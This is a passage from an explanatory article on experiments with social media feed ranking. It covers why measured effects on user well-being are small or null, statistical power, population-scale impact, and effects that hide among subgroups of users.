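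It also didn't measure the benefits of moderation to anyone else. A woman who no longer receives threats may be much better off, even if the people who would have read those threats feel a little worse. So the researchers don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating.

### Reading a small effect, or none

Most ranking experiments find little or no change in well-being. One of several possible reasons is that the feed doesn't matter much. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two experiments in which people gave up Facebook before an election, which improved their well-being or emotional state by 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations. If quitting Facebook has such a small effect, we shouldn't expect much from reordering the same posts.

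That argument assumes that everything on the platform affects people in the same direction. If envy of other people's holidays does harm and contact with friends does good, quitting removes both, and the effects partly cancel out. A ranking that reduced the envy but kept the contact could then help people more than quitting does. This could explain the toxicity trial's result, but the trial's estimate could also be too high.

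Many experiments are too small to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) in a simple comparison, researchers need about 6,300 people in each group. For 0.02 SD, they need about 39,000. Measuring the same people before and after reduces these numbers, but only 3,739 people, spread over six groups, completed the final survey of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Its finding on well-being is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was large enough to rule out all but the smallest average effects.

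Small effects can matter when a platform has many users. Suppose that 10% of users have poor well-being by some cutoff, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a new ranking raises everyone's score by 0.02 SD. The share below the cutoff falls to about 9.65%. On a platform with 100 million users, about 350,000 fewer people would be below the cutoff, although no user would notice the change and few experiments could detect it.

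Experiments with browser extensions probably also understate what a platform could do, because participants still see the old feed on their phones. And the extensions change the feed only for participants. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and journalists might write differently, which would change everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect this effect to make the benefits larger. It could equally make a harm larger, for example if friends stopped posting because hardly anyone saw their posts.

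The survey questions may be too broad to detect the effects of ranking. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported how often in recent weeks they had felt cheerful or woken up feeling rested. Sleep, work and money affect those answers far more than the order of posts on a laptop does. One platform told the workshop on non-engagement signals that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues also report a suggestion to ask people about their last session, which is broader than asking about a single post and more sensitive to changes in ranking than asking about their lives.

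Averages can also hide the people who are affected most. An average improvement of 1% might be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users and nothing for the rest. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and a platform that showed half as many might see no change in its average well-being score. Researchers at YouTube have described one way to look for such cases by judging a change by its effect on the 5% of users who see the most unhealthy content.
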